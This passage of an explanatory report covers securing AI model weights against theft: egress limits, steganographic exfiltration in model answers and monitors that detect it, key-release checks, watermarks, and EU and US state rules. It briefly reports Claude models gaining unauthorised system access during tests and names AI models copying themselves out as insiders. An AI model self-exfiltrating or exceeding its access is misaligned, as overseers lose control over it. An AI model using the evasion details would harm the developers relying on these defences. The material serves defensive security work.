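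A company can lower the limit by compressing its answers before they cross the boundary. In Rinberg's tests on real chatbot conversations, a language model compressed answers to 18% of their size without losing any text, and to 9% after specialised training. Asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly reduced maths and coding answers to about 3%. At these rates, Rinberg's one day becomes roughly 6, 11 or 33 days. Compression requires extra computing on both sides of the boundary, since another copy of the compressing model has to restore the text.

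Egress limits don't protect small files. Rinberg estimates that a team of about 20 people produces 0.7 GB of outgoing traffic a day. An adapter for a fine-tuned model is often 10 to 200 MB, so under a limit set at that rate it could be copied out in 20 minutes to 7 hours.

### Terabytes that move inside the fleet

The serving nodes send out little data, but the system that supplies them constantly moves terabytes. In the illustrative fleet, replacing 100 nodes a week takes 100 TB of internal traffic, and each new model takes another 500 TB, so a large transfer between two nodes is not a sign of theft.

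Weights mostly flow towards the serving nodes, so a company can allow fast downloads while strictly limiting outbound traffic. But some parts of the system routinely send weights out, such as a registry that synchronises with another region or a service that makes backups. Each needs an exception to the limit, which an intruder who takes over its account can also use. The company can narrow each exception by allowing only encrypted files to a fixed destination.

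An intruder might also send the weights from a serving node to a less guarded research or monitoring machine in the same company, and a limit at the outer edge wouldn't affect that transfer. Research machines often have fast internet access because engineers need it, so the same 1 TB could then leave in a couple of hours. The October intruder at Fireworks got into development machines, so attackers can reach machines like these. The company therefore needs a second limit around the serving nodes. A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy can't provide it, because it doesn't cap how much data pods send.

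Both limits work only if the boundary has no gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. The incidents involved the models' actions, not their weights, but the same kind of mistake would let weights out.

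### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls among more than 100 security measures. The controls slow outgoing traffic from the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block a transfer that uses unusual bandwidth. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights out before being detected. It also reports that introducing the controls forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its detection generally.

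The same announcement describes two-party authorisation for access to weights. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, explains that a second employee has to approve each access request. The report lists eight other controls, three of which bear directly on copies leaving:

- Cloud storage rules stop anyone from writing weights to locations outside the company's perimeter.
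- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, which is meant to make a stolen credential useless on the thief's own machines.
- A central system collects logs and looks for unusual patterns.

Two-person approval suits requests from staff. Nobody could approve each download by 500 serving nodes, so an intruder using a node's own identity doesn't need a second person's approval. Two employees working together could also get past the requirement.

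Anthropic does not intend these protections to stop sophisticated insiders or states with advanced attack methods. According to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next report repeats the ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them without showing which. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the February list gives the bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't work out how many days the limit would add to a theft.

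OpenAI described similar measures in 2024 for its research clusters. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists measures to protect unreleased weights, including approval by several people, private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic and detection methods that OpenAI keeps secret. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access.

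### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A model server has to send out answers, so a thief who controls one might hide the weights in them. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token, and an altered server can choose among them to encode data while the answer still reads normally. This technique is called steganography.

Brown and colleagues calculated how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters if the thief had 200,000 fake accounts and could hide data in a tenth of the output. The whole model would take 16 years with text alone, or about four months if each account also received one image a day. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut this to about six months with text alone and about four days with images. That much compression leaves half a bit per parameter, though, and in their test a small model was noticeably worse at 0.58 bits.

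Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking a model's answers for signs that its weights are being smuggled out. The server picks tokens at random using a seed, a starting number that makes the choices repeatable. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of logged answers, repeats the calculation with the same seed and looks for tokens that an uncompromised server would not have chosen. This takes less computation than generating the answers, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process it in one pass.

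Servers that haven't been tampered with can give different answers to the same prompt, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was sent the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, its answers branched at about 5% of points. A system that checks answers for hidden data has to tolerate such differences, so a thief can still hide some data among them. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, checking left a thief less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data. At 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

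The paper gives the share of honest tokens flagged by mistake as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even at the lower rate, about one in twenty honest answers of 500 tokens would be flagged, which is too many for people at a large provider to investigate. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the flags.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's answers for signs of weight exfiltration. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. An answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by more than one, and an answer without a mismatch multiplies it by less than one. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. The update rule keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs, as long as the prompts and the serving software stay like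 those used to calibrate it.

They tested the monitor on four open models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. It never flagged an honest stream, and it detected every theft by a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. They also turned the 2025 rule into an alarm that goes off at the first token in the rule's worst category, a use the 2025 paper had not proposed. This alarm flagged nearly every honest stream and missed every theft by a thief without the seed.

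A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit the changes to places where honest servers also disagree. The monitor caught every such stream at 0.026 hidden bits per token on one 32-billion-parameter model, but none at 0.030 on a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a whole model is still very slow. If the company sends out 1 TB of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, and every token carries hidden data, stealing the full 1 TB model would take almost three years and the 72 GB version about 11 weeks. Stealing a 32-byte data key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen short answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect small secrets.

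The method covers only the model's answers, so Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief can't signal through anything else, such as the timing of replies. They also assume that no one has tampered with the logs or the trusted server. The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the company another place to guard.

### What the distribution system can record

The services that deliver weights can each record part of what happens to them.

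| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry downloads | Which credential fetched which file, and when | Copies that nodes pass to each other or that someone takes from a node's drive |
| Key requests | Which machine or program received a data key, and for which release | Replicas that load decrypted weights from another GPU or a memory snapshot |
| Peer transfers | Which node fetched pieces, and from where | Requests that go straight to a peer without the scheduler |
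| Filesystem mounts | Which machine attached which folder | Individual file reads |

None of these records shows what a machine does with the weights once it has them. They are also useful only if the company keeps them for as long as a theft might take. A company that kept its logs for 60 days would have lost those from the first month by the end of a 93-day transfer at 1 megabit per second.

### Matching key releases to replicas

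The company can compare these records with its own plans. Suppose the illustrative fleet encrypts its weights, and a key service releases the data key each time a replica starts. The scheduler, which decides what runs where, keeps a separate list of the replicas it started.

| One week in the fleet (illustration) | Key releases |
|---|---|
| Replicas on replacement nodes | 100 |
| Extra replicas at busy times | 40 |
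| Replicas restarted after a crash | 12 |
| **Expected from the scheduler's list** | **152** |
| **Recorded by the key service** | **155** |

An engineer matches each key release to a replica by machine and time, and three are left over. Two went to replicas that crashed while loading and requested the key again, but the scheduler had counted only one start for each. The third went to a machine that was not supposed to run a replica. Someone had started one there by hand from the approved template, so it passed every check and received the key. The machine now holds a readable copy of the weights. The company should disconnect it from the network but leave it running, because its memory may hold the only evidence, and then check what it has sent.

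Comparing only the totals could have missed the extra key release. If a different replica had copied its weights from a neighbour's GPU without requesting a key, its missing release would have offset the extra one. Each release has to be matched to a replica and each replica to a release, and any replica without a release needs an explanation, such as a recorded transfer from a peer.

A weekly check could find the extra machine days after the weights have left, because a 1 TB file takes only a little over two hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. A program can compare each key release with the scheduler's list of replicas within minutes, or the key service can refuse any request that doesn't match the list. Refusing would prevent the extra copy, but an error in the list would then stop real replicas from starting.

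An intruder can evade the check by copying weights from a real replica, since every record then matches. A cluster administrator can do the same by scheduling a real replica and copying its weights. The company can make this harder by also comparing the scheduler's list with the changes a second person approved and with the cloud provider's list of rented machines.

### Marking each copy

A hidden mark in the weights can show where a leaked copy came from. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message, enough to record a time and a server's location, across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a small model. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and they could still read the whole message after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose.

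Marking every node's copy separately would give each one a different digest, so nodes could no longer share pieces or check them against one published value. A company could instead mark one copy per region, or have each node add its mark after loading. An intruder with full control of a node could skip the mark added after loading, but a regional mark would already be in the file.

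## What do laws and company commitments require?

Companies choose most of the protections described so far, but governments have begun to set minimum expectations. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models has an appendix on protecting weights. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law with one clause on securing weights. Some developers also publish their own commitments.

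### Who follows the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them against theft and other security threats. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

By April 2026, 28 organisations had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed. Few of the 28 have models advanced enough for that chapter to apply to them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

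The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) exempts a model from the chapter's security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But the glossary doesn't define "inferior", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that is weaker overall but stronger at, say, hacking. As open models improve, the commitment also stops covering a developer's older models while customers are still using them.

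For other models, the commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so it covers a model in commercial service. The appendix doesn't define "unreleased" weights, but this rule implies that weights stay unreleased as long as the public can't download them.

### Appendix 4, clause by clause

The appendix pairs each security objective with a measure for achieving it. A signatory can replace a measure with another that meets the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Signatories can also phase in the measures as their models become more capable.

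The table applies the appendix to the illustrative fleet of 500 nodes, before any of the weight files are encrypted.

| Clause | What it calls for | In the fleet (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) | A secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights | 511 entries, for 500 nodes and 11 other places |
| 4.2 (2) | Access management on those devices, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Applies to every node's drive as well as the registry |
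| 4.2 (3) | Encryption in storage and transport with at least 256-bit security, and keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip inside a machine | Unencrypted transfers between peers fall short |
| 4.2 (4) | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not persist | Nodes may not decrypt the files onto their drives |
| 4.2 (5) | Confidential computing with attestation, "as appropriate" | Depends on the GPUs and on how dangerous the model is |
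| 4.2 (6) | Access to data centres only for staff who need it, with regular inspections | Depends on the cloud provider if the company rents its servers |
| 4.3 (1) | Explicit approval of each person and program with access, multi-factor authentication, and a review at least every six months | 1,115 read paths to review |
| 4.3 (2) | Security reviews of all software that can reach the weights | Includes the inference engine and the peer-to-peer software |
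| 4.3 (3) | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | Includes egress limits |
| 4.3 (4) | A limit on the number of people with less restricted access | 84 people have a read path |
| 4.4 | Background checks, training on insider threats, isolation of the models themselves | Checks on all 84 people |
| 4.5 | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, intrusion detection on all networks and devices | Monitoring software on every node |

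Clause 4.1 adds general office security, such as email filtering and software updates.

The register is the most useful requirement for a serving fleet. It needs only 511 entries to cover all 1,511 copies, because each node's three copies are on one device. Keeping it correct is harder, since a fleet that replaces 100 nodes a week adds 5,200 entries a year. If the company deletes an entry when a node leaves, the register will look complete at the end of the year even if thousands of departed machines still hold the weights. The objective is "accountability over all copies", so an entry should probably stay until the company has confirmed that the copies it covers are gone.

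The encryption clause is harder to interpret because it calls for weights to be "always encrypted" but adds "as appropriate". A company could argue that the default encryption in cloud storage meets the measure. It would be harder to argue that this meets the objective of preventing unauthorised access, since anyone with a stolen login can still read the files. The envelope encryption and per-boot keys described earlier don't rely on a TPM, so a company using either would have to present it as an alternative, which seems reasonable.

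Clause 4.2 (4) also rules out memory snapshots, which speed up scaling, unless the company encrypts them itself before saving them.

The access rules seem to be written for staff. Machines or programs hold 1,031 of the fleet's 1,115 read paths, and a serving node can't confirm a login on a phone. For those paths, the company would need a substitute such as attestation.

### Which attackers the code has in mind

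Each signatory has to set a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include at least outside criminals and insiders. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside criminals as roughly ten experienced professionals who have no existing access to the target and spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Insiders include senior managers, spies who have joined the company, people who leak information by accident, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The definition of insiders covers anyone with access to sensitive resources, so it could also include a cloud operator's administrators.

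This minimum is close to what RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. A signatory has to include states among the attackers it plans for only if it expects them to attack, but a company with one of the best models in the world would find it hard to justify leaving them out.

### What three American states require

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers above both thresholds must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. This clause appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education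 (RAISE) Act*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" the subject | "In detail" how the developer "handles" it | How the developer "approaches" it |
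| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its framework duty starts a year later.

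None of the laws defines "unreleased". One reading is that a model is released once customers can use it. The laws use the word this way when they require developers to publish each new model's "release date". The duty to describe how the weights are protected would then end at about the time the developer copied them to 500 serving nodes.

On the second reading, weights are released only when the developer publishes them. This reading is probably right, though a developer could still argue for the first. Each law defines "model weight" as a separate term, so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, not the model. The first reading would also, oddly, let a developer end its duty by handing the weights to a partner, because the laws count giving another company a model to copy as deployment.

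The clause covers less than the EU code even on the second reading. It concerns modification and transfer, and a forgotten copy in a build cache involves neither until someone takes it. The laws also let developers choose which practices to adopt. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow the developer's own framework. If a framework promised to track every copy, a forgotten disk image could put the developer in breach. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, though New York also requires detail.

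Illinois's audits could reveal such gaps. The auditor can see unredacted documents and has to assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which doesn't require a count of the copies of the weights.

### When a theft has to be reported

Under the state laws, stealing weights is by itself a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so stealing a model and running it quietly would not trigger a report. The laws also keep incident reports out of public records.

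The EU code is stricter. A signatory must tell the AI Office within five days of learning of, or reasonably suspecting, a serious security breach involving the theft of weights. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so the company doesn't have to prove that anyone took them. The first report can be incomplete, but the signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A signatory in Fireworks' position could not have waited a month to be sure before reporting.

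These reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so neither the code nor the state laws would necessarily make a theft of weights public.

### What the developers promise

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found measures to secure weights in 11 developers' policies but warned that some of the policies differ substantially. Four of the largest developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, have signed the security chapter of the EU code, so their security goals must all cover at least outside criminals and insiders. Each developer chooses which other attackers to cover and explains the choice in a report to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, so the four goals are hard to compare from outside.

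The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July distinguishes what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Model's ability | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
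| Replacing scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automating AI research | Ambitious security research projects, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, and protection against malicious employees with the highest access |

Anthropic is unusually open that it recommends the protections in the last column without promising them. It says it can't commit to them on its own, because a developer that paused to build them could fall behind less careful competitors. SL4 is therefore not a commitment for any of the three abilities.

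In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that the protections are not meant to stop, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The group had been limited to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The current policy still defines its plan by reference to ASL-3, so these insiders still seem to be excluded. This is in tension with the EU code, which counts senior researchers and infiltrators as insiders, but Anthropic could keep the exclusion in its own policy and set a broader goal for the code. The policy leaves legal requirements that go further to separate documents, and Anthropic has published one for SB 53 that covers the protection of weights.

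The same log contains nonbinding plans from October 2024 that are relevant to inference servers. Anthropic intended to give researchers tools that never access the weights directly, and to plant fake weights whose use would reveal an intruder. Fake weights could be especially useful in a registry or on a shared filesystem, where no legitimate program would have reason to open them.

A cloud company that sells access to a developer's model may run the inference servers itself, so a promise about weights is incomplete unless it specifies whose machines it covers. OpenAI's 2024 account of its security, discussed in the previous section, was about research clusters. Anthropic's plans for the two weapons thresholds do not distinguish between its own servers and its partners'.

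### Three copies from the illustrative fleet

These texts differ most clearly on copies that a company is likely to overlook. Suppose the fleet has left an unencrypted copy of the weights in each of three places. The state-law column assumes that a model in commercial service counts as unreleased. The last column uses the standard Anthropic recommends and expects to meet for the first ability in the table above. That standard is a strong case that stolen weights won't make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely.

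| Copy (illustration) | EU code | State laws | Anthropic's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached weights on a drive returned to its manufacturer | Covered until securely deleted | Covered if the return counts as an unauthorised transfer | Matters if the drive holds enough to run the model |
| Snapshot of a node's disk | Covered, with its own entry in the register | Covered once someone moves it without permission | Matters, because it is complete |
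| Replica in a partner's registry | Covered, but the partner controls the storage | Covered only through the developer's framework | Matters as much as any other copy |

The alerts in the EU code would not help with the returned drive, because they are triggered by copying, not by a drive leaving in a box. The register would help if it listed drives as well as nodes. A drive holding a sixth of the model still counts under the code but would matter much less under Anthropic's standard. The code doesn't define "securely deleted", but if the node had used a per-boot key, the company could cite NIST's guidance on destroying keys.

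A disk snapshot is easy to cover under the code because it sits in a known storage account. The main risk is that an engineer creates one without telling whoever keeps the register. The company can reduce this risk by building the register from the cloud provider's list of images and snapshots instead of relying on staff to report them.

The partner's replica is the hardest of the three copies to cover. The code commits a signatory to protect "their models and their physical infrastructure", but the replica is a copy of the developer's model in the partner's data centre. Even if the partner has also signed the code, its commitment covers only its own models. The state laws have the same gap, since their duties fall on whoever trained the model. The developer would have to write the register, the access reviews and the five-day reporting deadline into its contract with the partner, and rely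 on the partner to comply. If the developer encrypted the replica and released the key only to attested servers, a forgotten copy in the partner's registry would be unreadable even if the partner broke the contract.
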